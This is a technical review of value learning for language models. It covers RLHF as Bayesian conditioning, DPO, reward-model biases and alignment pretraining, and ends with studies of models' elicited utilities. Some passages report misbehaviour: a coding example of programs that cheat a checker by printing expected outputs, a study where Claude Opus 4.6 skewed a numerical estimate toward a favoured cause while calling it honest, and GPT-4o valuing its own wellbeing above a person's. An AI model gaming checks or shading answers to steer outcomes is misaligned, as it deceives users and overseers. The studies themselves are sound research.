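Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence, and the trained model as the posterior. Suppose the reward for a text is the logarithm of the probability that it is inoffensive, and $\beta$ is 1. Training to the optimum then multiplies the reference model's probability for each text by $\exp(r)$, the probability that the text is inoffensive, and rescales. The result is the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

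The prior can outweigh the raters. Suppose the reference model has two possible answers to a question and gives the blunt one nine times as often as the tactful one. Raters prefer the tactful answer, and its reward is higher by $2\beta$. The new odds in favour of the blunt answer are

$$9 \times e^{-2} \approx 1.22$$

which is a probability of about 55%. A perfectly trained model is therefore still blunt more often than not, although its reward function favours tact. An observer who took the model's usual answer as the one people prefer would get the raters wrong.

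The developer decides how much the prior counts by setting $\beta$. If the reward gap is 1, a $\beta$ of 0.5 gives the 55% above. Lowering it to 0.1 reduces the probability of the blunt answer to 0.04%, while raising it to 5 gives 88%. This is one reason not to take the Bayesian reading too literally, since a statistician's update depends on how convincing the evidence is, and here the developer chooses that. The prior is also a distribution over texts, so a model's tendency to write blunt answers isn't an estimate that people like bluntness.

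Real training may not reach the optimum either. Hubinger and colleagues note that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little help choosing settings such as $\beta$. Still, the formula extends beyond single answers. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it for an agent's whole course of action, with one reward for the complete run.

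### Recovering the reward from two models

If a trained model is at the optimum, we can work backwards to its reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt. In the example, the odds in favour of the blunt answer fell from 9 to 1.22. The logarithm of 1.22/9 is −2, so the two models together reveal the gap of $2\beta$ that the trained model's probabilities concealed.

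Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this equation to do without a separate reward model. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares them. Write $\rho(y)$ for the new model's probability for response $y$ divided by the reference model's. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability that she picks $y_1$ over $y_2$:

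$$P(y_1 \text{ over } y_2) = \frac{\rho(y_1)^{\beta}}{\rho(y_1)^{\beta} + \rho(y_2)^{\beta}}$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model to make the raters' choices as likely as possible under this formula. The kitchen robot did the same calculation with a hundred mornings of tea and coffee, but here the estimated reward comes from the ratio of two language models' probabilities. When Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train a model to summarise Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated its summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained by reinforcement learning.

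They also prove that the method can represent any reward function, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, which the picks can't determine. For example, a rater who compares two answers about chess and then two answers about grief doesn't reveal whether she cares more about good advice on chess or on grief.

### Why a ratio can measure what probability can't

Rafailov and colleagues describe a misconception that half of people believe. A good predictor has to account for it, but nobody wants an assistant to repeat it half the time. The earlier example of a wrong slogan and twenty correct phrasings shows how a ratio helps. Suppose preference training raises the total probability of the correct answer from 80% to 90% and halves the slogan's probability.

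| | Each correct phrasing | The slogan |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Probability after training | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| Log-probability after training | −3.10 | −3.00 |
| Log-ratio of after to before | 0.12 | −0.69 |

Even after training, the slogan is more probable than any single correct phrasing, so it ranks first by log-probability. It ranks last by the log-ratio, where the number of ways to phrase an answer cancels because it affects both models' probabilities. Much of the length penalty cancels for the same reason.

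A plain log-probability is also a log-ratio, with a reference model that picks tokens uniformly at random. This model gives all texts of the same length the same probability, so dividing by it doesn't change how they rank. Human writing differs from random tokens mainly in being spelled correctly and making sense, so a reward measured against this model is mostly a reward for correct spelling and coherence.

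The log-ratio between two models carries information about people's values only if people's choices produced the difference between the models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, point out that for practically any two models, we can regard one as the result of training the other on a reward equal to their log-ratio. If someone fine-tunes a model on Scottish weather reports, the log-ratio will be higher for text about rain, whether or not anyone prefers rain.

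Even then it depends on an answer's particular wording. The log-probability rewards that Razin and colleagues tested were log-ratios of this kind, and they did badly when answers were reworded.

### Single tokens again

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what DPO implies for single tokens. With a penalty for leaving the reference model in place of the entropy bonus, the equations of the token-level decision process give

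$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s \oplus a) - V(s)$$

A token's log-ratio is therefore its reward plus the change it makes to the soft value. This is reward shaping again, so human preferences don't determine the rewards of individual tokens any better than prediction did.

The log-ratios can still show where a response goes wrong. In one example, a Reddit user had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and received an offer of $38,000 for an entry-level job. Rafailov and colleagues altered a correct summary of the post to say the offer was $250,000 for a management job. The log-ratios changed at the false words and little elsewhere, although raters had only compared complete summaries. Rafailov and colleagues judged this by eye on a few examples, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

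DPO can also make a preferred response less likely. Suppose two responses each have a probability of 0.10, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.08 and the other to 0.02. The log-ratios now favour the preferred response by log 4, or 1.39, so the model fits the rater's choice better than before. But it also produces that response less often, and the missing 0.10 has gone to responses she never saw. Some decline is expected if developers first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, as they often do, because the average log-ratio over the reference model's own text must fall below zero once the two models differ. The choice data cover only the responses the rater saw, so where the rest of the probability goes depends on how the network generalises.

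### What the reward model already contains

Developers usually build a reward model out of a language model, so it starts with what the language model learned from predicting text. Christian and colleagues studied how much of this remains in ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. They then compared how the models ranked words that human experts had classed as about agency, such as "success" and "skills", or communion, such as "love" and "friends".

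The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. When the prompts asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. In one pair, which the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

The difference was already present in the word probabilities of the underlying models, including the versions before post-training. Christian and colleagues also calculated the reward that would turn one family's assistant models into the other's. The raw log-ratio of a token's probabilities under the two models was unsuitable, because it can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would ever write. A junk token with a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama has a log-ratio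 of 6.9, whereas a word that goes from 10% to 60% has a log-ratio of only 1.8. They therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. With this correction, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model.

To test whether human preference data could remove the difference, they trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference shrank at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. A Qwen-based reward model still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team's method deliberately preserves the original model's language abilities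 and may preserve its biases too.

One-word answers are a narrow test, and a high score for the word "freedom" may have little effect on an answer about tax returns. But the finding makes sense in Bayesian terms, because inferring rewards from choices requires a prior over reward functions, and here the base model supplies it. Raters presumably compare few answers that differ in whether they favor love or freedom, so their choices leave much of that prior unchanged. Dividing by the reference model removes its writing habits from the result, but it doesn't remove the reward model's prior about things the raters never compared.

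### Text about machines

Another way to deal with what a base model learns from its training text is to change that text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, using very small models of 124 million parameters. In one experiment, an automatic classifier scored each sentence of the training text for toxicity, and the researchers marked the sentence "good" or "bad" at the start. The model could then learn from insulting text without learning to produce it when given the "good" mark. Its average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pre-training. Unlike the usual next-token data, this training text included a verdict on each sentence, though the verdict came from a classifier rather than a person.

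*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compares four models whose training text differed in its discussion of AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was pre-trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

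They then gave the base models questions about what an AI assistant would do, each with a good option and a bad one. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow either the developers' specification or the AI's own values. The table shows the percentage of the time each model picked the bad option. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second.

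| Training text | Situations like those in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9 | 6 |

All four models then went through the same post-training, which included DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still picked the bad option 34% of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. Adding that text only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as including it throughout. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues offer only a tentative explanation for this.

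These results fit the view that post-training selects a persona from those the base model can already simulate. They also show that a model's behavior can depart far from what the people who wrote its training text wanted. Many people who write about power-hungry machines do so as a warning, and a reader inferring their preferences would conclude that they don't want machines to seek power. Yet removing such warnings, along with most other discussion of AI, made the model less likely to choose power.

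Two-option questions are much easier than the long tasks that agents carry out in 2026, and Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind. They also left out reinforcement learning on checkable problems, so their results don't show whether the effect would persist after such training.

### Why did she pick that one?

A clear record of someone's choices may not show the reason for them. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, imagine a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain her treatment. By coincidence, they all practise family medicine. A good assistant would look for another doctor who explains things, but a poor one might send her to family doctors whether or not they explain things.

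They turned this into a test of nine language models. Each model read 5, 20 or 40 examples of a user choosing between two AI tools, with a value paired with a surface feature in every example. The user might always prefer a tool that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The test question then swapped the pairing, and the model had to predict whether she would choose the harmless, informal tool or the fair, formal one. A model's score is the share of questions where it predicts that she will stick with the value.

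The average score was 0.30, and all nine models were below 0.5. The best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.40, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.23. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Telling the models explicitly to go by the underlying value raised the average only to 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because the surface features kept appearing in their reasoning. The score also depended on the user's value, and was 0.51 when that value was tradition.

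Strictly speaking, neither answer to these questions is wrong. Both explanations predict every example perfectly, so by Bayes' rule the examples don't change their relative odds, however many there are. The scores are consistent with this, at 0.31 after 5 examples and 0.30 after both 20 and 40. An observer who initially favoured neither explanation would score 0.5, so a score of 0.30 measures the models' prior, which apparently favours the idea that people choose by style. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value-based choice isn't always reasonable. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025 and are far behind current ones. The test also used examples in a prompt rather than training on preferences.

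The difficulty still applies to preference training. If the more accurate answer is nearly always the longer one, we can't tell from a rater's choices whether she cares about accuracy or length. A few pairs in which the shorter answer is more accurate would help much more than a million more pairs of the same kind.

### When a checker gives the score

In reinforcement learning on task rewards, a program rather than a human rater checks the model's answers. Someone has written the reward function, so it doesn't have to be inferred from behaviour. Value learning was supposed to replace this ordinary kind of reinforcement learning, and returning to it brings back the risk illustrated by the vacuum robot that dumps out its dirt. Sun and van der Schaar note that most tasks lack a rule that could do this checking, so developers still need rewards learned from people for those tasks.

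If developers keep the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the optimum has the same form as before. Suppose the reference model solves a coding task 10% of the time, the reward is 1 for a passing program and 0 for a failing one, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimal model then passes 99.96% of the time. All passing programs get the same reward, so their relative probabilities don't change. If 1% of the passing programs cheated, perhaps by printing the expected outputs without computing them, about 1% still will. Without the penalty, any mixture of passing programs is equally good, even if all of them cheat.

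Human preferences affect this training through decisions about which tasks to set, what the checker tests and how to count the score. Sun and van der Schaar give the example of the discount factor, which reduces a reward for each step it takes to earn. With a factor of 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens gets the same reward as one of 300. With a factor of 0.999999 per token, the longer answer gets about a quarter less. An engineer who sets the lower factor is expressing their own preference for brevity.

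## Do language models' own choices reveal consistent values?

In preference training, people choose between a model's responses. Researchers have also had models do the choosing. They show a model many pairs of outcomes, record which outcome it picks from each pair, and use these picks to fit a score to each outcome, which economists call a utility. These utilities describe the model's answers and are not an estimate of what people want.

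### From forced choices to a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and gave pairs of them to 23 language models. Each prompt asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". The researchers asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

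They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley-Terry in which the noise follows a bell curve. Each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the probability that the model picks $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is 0.84. If both variances are 2, it falls to 0.69.

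Cao and colleagues proved that any policy has a reward function, so a fit alone would be little evidence of consistent values. Mazeika and colleagues tested their fit in a way that could fail. They fitted utilities to the model's answers on about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, then predicted its answers on pairs they had left out. For a program that answered at random, the predictions were right 50.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

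The researchers looked for two properties, completeness and transitivity. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent. Decisive answers about most pairs are some evidence of completeness, because they suggest that the model has preferences to summarise. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, the horse to a mug and the mug to the kayak. Choosing at random between each pair of three outcomes would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so a low rate of cycles suggests that the answers fit on a single scale.

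Neither property shows that the scale has anything to do with values. If a program always picked whichever outcome came first in the alphabet, its choices would be complete and transitive. They wouldn't change if the options were swapped, but they would if the outcomes were reworded or translated. So if a model's choices stay the same when the outcomes are reworded, that is evidence that it responds to what the outcomes mean, but it doesn't show that the model would act to bring them about.

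### Coherence and scale

Larger models gave more coherent answers. The accuracy of the fitted utilities rose with a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.76), and was 92.0% for GPT-4o. Cycles fell below 1% in the largest models. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

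The utilities of larger models also resembled each other. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pre-training data cause this. That's plausible, but most of their experiments used chat models, which developers also post-train in similar ways. Comparing each chat model with its own base model would help separate the two explanations.

The most widely quoted finding concerns exchange rates between lives. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers didn't get these rates by offering the model such trades. They fitted a curve for each good, in which the utility of $N$ units is

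$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

and worked out what quantities would have equal utility. If two countries have the same slope $a$ but their intercepts differ by $\Delta b$, the exchange rate is $\exp(\Delta b / a)$. With an intercept gap of 1.15 and a slope of 0.5, one life in the favoured country is worth ten in the other. Halve the slope and it is worth a hundred. A model that pays little attention to the number of lives will therefore appear to accept shocking trades, even if it only slightly favours one country's name. The bias may be real, but the size of the exchange rate is a poor measure of it.

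Mazeika and colleagues also point out that the prompts don't specify what the model should assume about the current state of the world. A model that assumed cancer had already been cured might assign little utility to news of a cure.

### Does the question create the preference?

Models sometimes pick "A" whichever outcome it stands for. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between sooner and later rewards. It argues that a model whose choice changes with the order of the options "is not expressing a preference".

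Mazeika and colleagues reply that a model that has to answer shows indifference by always picking "A". GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, also made the utilities more accurate across many models.

This is a good reason to average, but it doesn't establish that models use the letter to signal indifference. A simple bias towards "A" would produce the same pattern with the car, because it would override weak preferences but not strong ones. Averaging would improve the fit in either case. Under both explanations, the ranking of very unequal outcomes still holds, but choices between nearly equal outcomes tell us little about a model's preferences.

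Forcing a model to choose between two options also hides doubt. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", and they gave these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. When models have to choose, an even split between the options can represent "Equal Preference" but not "Depends". Someone who says her choice between tea and coffee depends on the time of day isn't indifferent, and a single utility for tea would misdescribe her.

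A model's choices might also depend on how the questions are worded. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, with different option labels, with typos, and after long extracts from software projects. But many answers can change even when the correlation is strong. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) repeated 18 dilemmas in English translation, and between two and six of each model's answers flipped. Khan (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, warns that surveys of models' cultural values can likewise reflect the survey's design, and that researchers can mislead by choosing a narrow set of experiments.

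The utilities also depend heavily on the persona. Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B that it was various politicians and fitted utilities to each persona. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. So one network can produce many coherent utility functions. The one it produces without a persona might be a prediction of what a typical person would say, adjusted by post-training. The stability tests don't rule this out. They show that the default utilities are robust to many kinds of rewording, but a good prediction of a typical person would be robust too.

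### Making an outcome better

A real preference should also extend to new cases. If a model prefers making a river clean enough for fish over some other outcome, it should prefer making the river drinkable over that outcome at least as strongly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) turned each of 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. For each pairing of a ladder with an unrelated outcome, a model passed if its chance of picking the ladder's version never fell as the versions became more desirable.

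The 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of the time on average. But when asked to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time. They could evidently identify the better version, but their choices often didn't reflect this when they compared each version with something else. Larger models didn't reliably do better. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1%. Reasoning raised these figures to 58.6% and 74.3%.

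This is compatible with the high accuracy of the fitted utilities. Most random pairs of outcomes are far apart in utility, so a rough ranking predicts choices between them well, while the ladders test finer distinctions.

The pass rate is an imperfect measure of coherence, however, because a model also passes if strengthening the outcome makes no difference. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest rate, 80.1%, but its average curve was notably flat, so some of its passes may come from not responding to the improvements.

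GLM-4.5 Base, the only base model in the study, had the lowest rate, 10.1%. But Ajayi and colleagues scored this model by its probabilities and the others by their definite answers, which weakens the result as evidence that post-training creates coherence. Definite answers often produce ties, which pass, whereas probabilities rarely tie, so a tiny dip at any step is a failure. The 10.1% is also far above chance, since seven different numbers in random order would rise at every step only once in 5,040 times. A steadily rising curve fitted the base model's answers better than it fitted those of most other models, and position on the ladder helped to predict its choices for 99% of ladders. The base model had clearly learned which outcomes people describe as better, but it would need to know this to predict text whether or not it cared about those outcomes.

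### Do preferred outcomes make a model try harder?

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether language models, like people, work harder for things they want. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to seven post-trained models' choices about political policies, saving animals, and saving people of different religions and nationalities. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, so by the usual standard these models had coherent preferences.

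The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. They promised the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged the entries without seeing the promise. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice.

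| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the resulting text |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome in place of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An added plea for maximum effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" in place of "skilled" in describing the writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome in place of no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference, and the margin of error, from 48.7% to 53.6%, is consistent with only a small average effect. Larger gaps in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The plea for effort produced better essays than a prompt that the preferred outcomes did not improve on, so the models were not already writing as well as they could.

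The models' reaction to the harmful outcomes shows that they did take in the promise. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so this reaction could come from that training rather than from a general habit of working towards preferred outcomes. The experiment also had no human comparison, and a professional translator might produce much the same translation whichever charity benefited. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a coherent ranking needn't act as an incentive. Zhou and Ackerman acknowledge that they didn't test the latest frontier models and that other tasks might give different results.

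Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked five models how motivated they were, from 0 to 100, to do various tasks. In separate sessions, the models tended to choose and carry out the tasks they had rated higher. When a model chose the same task twice, it had rated that task about 12 points above the alternative on average. Ratings also correlated with the quality of the work, with coefficients between 0.33 and 0.41.

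But the tasks in these comparisons differed. A model that gives a low rating to counting to a billion and then does it badly may simply have predicted that it would do badly. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task fixed and changing only the reward. When Nahum and colleagues changed the incentives, their results largely agreed with Zhou and Ackerman's. Promising $1,000 raised the models' reported motivation and made them more likely to choose a task. Motivating prompts didn't consistently improve the work, though calling a task meaningless did make the work worse.

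Models' choices can also imply different values in different settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' one-off decisions with their play in strategic games. The one-off decisions implied more concern for the partner's payoff and for the environment than the games did.

### When the answer decides the outcome

Stronger evidence that preferences affect behaviour comes from tasks where a model can bring about an outcome by giving a particular answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user asked for the most accurate estimate possible, but also said that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send a donation to a good cause, and one on the other side would send it to a bad cause.

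In one run, the good cause won if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised its assumptions several times until it reached 36 million. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimates as honest. When the researchers reversed the rule so that a high estimate helped the good cause, most of the models they tested shifted their estimates upward.

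This test resembles the one with the crossed wires on the kitchen machine, because the number of giraffe spots stays the same and only the effect of the answer changes. A model that changes its answer in response, despite the user's request for accuracy, gives better evidence of a goal than one that ranks good causes above bad ones on a questionnaire. But the prompt still labels the causes as good and bad, and some models interpreted the bet as a request to help the good one, an interpretation that appears explicitly in Qwen's reasoning.

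Betley and colleagues also tested preferences that the prompt didn't mention. They had models rate 100 leisure activities and, in separate conversations, asked them to pick one of two activities at random for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. When it could use a clock to get a random number, the correlation fell only to 0.53, because the model often decided how to interpret the time after seeing it. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation was 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting. The researchers couldn't rule out that the ratings partly reflected what the models thought would be good for the friends.

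They also found some effect on persistence. They told models to send bitcoin to various recipients with a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts. The number of attempts correlated with how much the model said it liked a donation to that recipient (0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro). The experiment was exploratory, and trained caution about controversial recipients could lower both the ratings and the number of attempts. Still, they found the kind of effect that Zhou and Ackerman had looked for and not found, though they used newer models and a different task.

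Together, the experiments suggest that some post-trained models have preferences consistent enough to predict, and that these preferences bias certain decisions even when the user asks the model not to let them. The evidence doesn't support the idea that a single utility function guides everything a model does.

### Weights on honesty and kindness

Another approach is to fit a model of how people make trade-offs, rather than a ranking of outcomes. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted the weights in Yoon and colleagues' model of polite speech to language models' answers. They told the models how many stars out of five a speaker would give someone's cake, then asked which of eight remarks the speaker would make.

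Versions of Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models that reasoned before answering put more weight on information relative to kindness than versions that didn't. The fitted weights also depended heavily on instructions. Instructions to be informative or kind moved the weights in the expected direction, and further than the same goals had moved people's weights.

The basic question also asked what the speaker would be "most likely to say". A model that answers this well has predicted what a person would say, so its weights may reflect its predictions about people more than any priorities of its own. Murthy and colleagues also put the model in the speaker's place and in the role of an assistant, but they averaged over these framings in their main comparison with people.

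Murthy and colleagues then followed eight training runs, one for each combination of two starting models, two sets of preference data and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the data or the method. This resembles the lasting difference between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma. Murthy and colleagues call the starting models base models, but these had already been instruction-tuned, so the runs don't show what weights next-token prediction alone produces.

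### Coherent decisions with someone else's utilities

Coherence doesn't require a model to have utilities of its own. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, supplied the costs of mistakes in the prompt and checked whether small post-trained models acted on them. In one case, giving academic support to a student who doesn't need it costs 100, and failing to support one who then drops out costs 1,000. Giving support is the better choice if the probability of dropping out is at least

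$$p^* = \frac{100}{100 + 1000} \approx 0.091$$

A model that estimates this probability at 0.3 should therefore give support, because the expected loss is 70 if it does and 300 if it does nothing.

When asked for a direct answer, the six models contradicted their stated probabilities in a quarter to half of their decisions. They also changed their probabilities when the researchers introduced the costs, even though the evidence about the student had not changed. Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on examples that kept each model's original probability and showed the decision that followed from it. The three most capable models, when trained to work through the calculation, then made the wrong decision in fewer than 2% of cases presented in familiar ways, but they still had more difficulty when the costs were described in unfamiliar ways.

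The researchers also left out some of the costs to see whether the models would notice that no decision was justified. Before training, the models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in 11% to 43% of cases when answering directly. After training on short answers, every model did so in at least 85% of cases.

These models became more coherent without developing a preference about whether students should stay at university. Someone who considered unnecessary support ten times worse than a dropout could reverse the penalties, and a well-trained model would then withhold support unless it estimated that the student had at least a 91% chance of dropping out. So when a model's choices fit a utility function, we still have to find out whether the function came from the prompt, post-training or the text the model learned to predict.

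### What would count for a base model?

The behavioural experiments all used post-trained models, so they don't show whether a base model has values. Repeating the questionnaires on base models would help only a little, because a base model's answer depends on which character the text implies is answering. Researchers could learn more by asking a base model the giraffe question in the voices of many characters and reversing the donation rule for each.

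A model that predicts text well should skew a dishonest fundraiser's estimates in whichever direction helps her charity. It should skew estimates the other way for someone who wants the charity to fail, and not at all for a careful zoologist. In each case it would be predicting the character correctly. A bias towards the same cause whichever character the model was writing as would be more interesting, especially if it were stronger than the bias of real people in those positions. Researchers would need data from such people to make that comparison, because a base model that favours children's hospitals as much as most people do may only be predicting what people would write.

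## What would a theory of value learning for language models have to change?

Value learning requires a chooser, her options, her choice and a rule that connects the choice to what she wants. Existing text seldom contains more than the choice. Proposals for adapting the theory to language models differ in which of these four elements they try to recover and which they do without.

### Inferring aims within a conversation

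The smallest change is to learn the values of the person using the model instead of the values of everyone who wrote the training text. A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, but its predictions change with every message, so it can infer what the user wants from what she has said so far. This in-context value learning again uses the hidden variable for the writer, but the writer is now the user, who can answer the model's questions.

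Suppose a user pastes in a paragraph and asks the model to fix it. Perhaps 70% of people who ask this want the grammar corrected and 30% want the paragraph rewritten. The model corrects the grammar, and she replies that it still sounds stiff. If 10% of people who wanted corrections and 60% of those who wanted a rewrite would say this, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she wants a rewrite from 30% to 72%. A good next-token predictor has to do something similar, because people who want a rewrite go on to say different things from people who want corrections.

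This keeps most of the assistance game, but instead of a single reward function for all text, it uses aims that may last only as long as the conversation.

But prediction supplies only the learning half of the game, in which the model guesses what the user wants. Whether it uses that guess to help her depends on post-training, where other people taught it how to act on a user's wishes by choosing between responses. Models can also misread a user's choices, as they did when they predicted that a user would pick AI tools by their surface features.

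### Building houses with AssistanceZero

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant on a full assistance game. They criticized training on raters' preferences because raters can be fooled into rewarding unhelpful responses, and because scoring one response at a time gives an assistant little reason to ask a question that would help later.

Their game takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A human player sees the blueprint of a house, but the assistant doesn't. Both can place and break blocks in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. They each gain a point for every correct action either of them takes and lose a point for every wrong one. There are over $10^{400}$ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

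PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this. An assistant that doesn't know the goal usually places the wrong block, so it mostly learned to do nothing. Even after the researchers adjusted its training, the assistant built only 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. Its network has four outputs:

- how promising each action looks
- how well the rest of the game is likely to go
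- which block belongs at each point of the finished house
- what the human will do next

The assistant uses its guesses about the house and the human to simulate what would follow from various actions, then picks an action based on these simulations. AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, searches in much the same way, but it has the rules for scoring and for what happens next, while AssistanceZero has to predict both. AssistanceZero learns to guess the house and the human's actions with the same kind of loss used to train next-token predictors.

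The assistant also needs simulated people to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight models of them. The model that approximated the Boltzmann choice model, the usual rule for connecting rewards to behaviour, was the worst at predicting what people did, even though everybody in the game knew exactly what the builder wanted. Its loss was 12.2, compared with 1.9 for a network that imitated them. It also finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. The imitator was too slow. The researchers settled on a hybrid that searches for good actions but favours those to which the imitator gives a high probability.

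The table shows how different assistants did with the hybrid model as the builder.

| Assistant | Blocks the builder placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's next action | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, fine-tuned on an expert human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

The assistant in the second row is the closest to a base model. It learned to predict builders' actions from 10,000 simulated games without seeing the blueprints, and it took the action it predicted only when it was confident. It was almost no help, because the builder was about to take that action anyway. A useful assistant complements the builder's work, for example by finishing the roof while she starts on another part of the house.

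Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned predictor and 4.0 for an expert human. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest of them.

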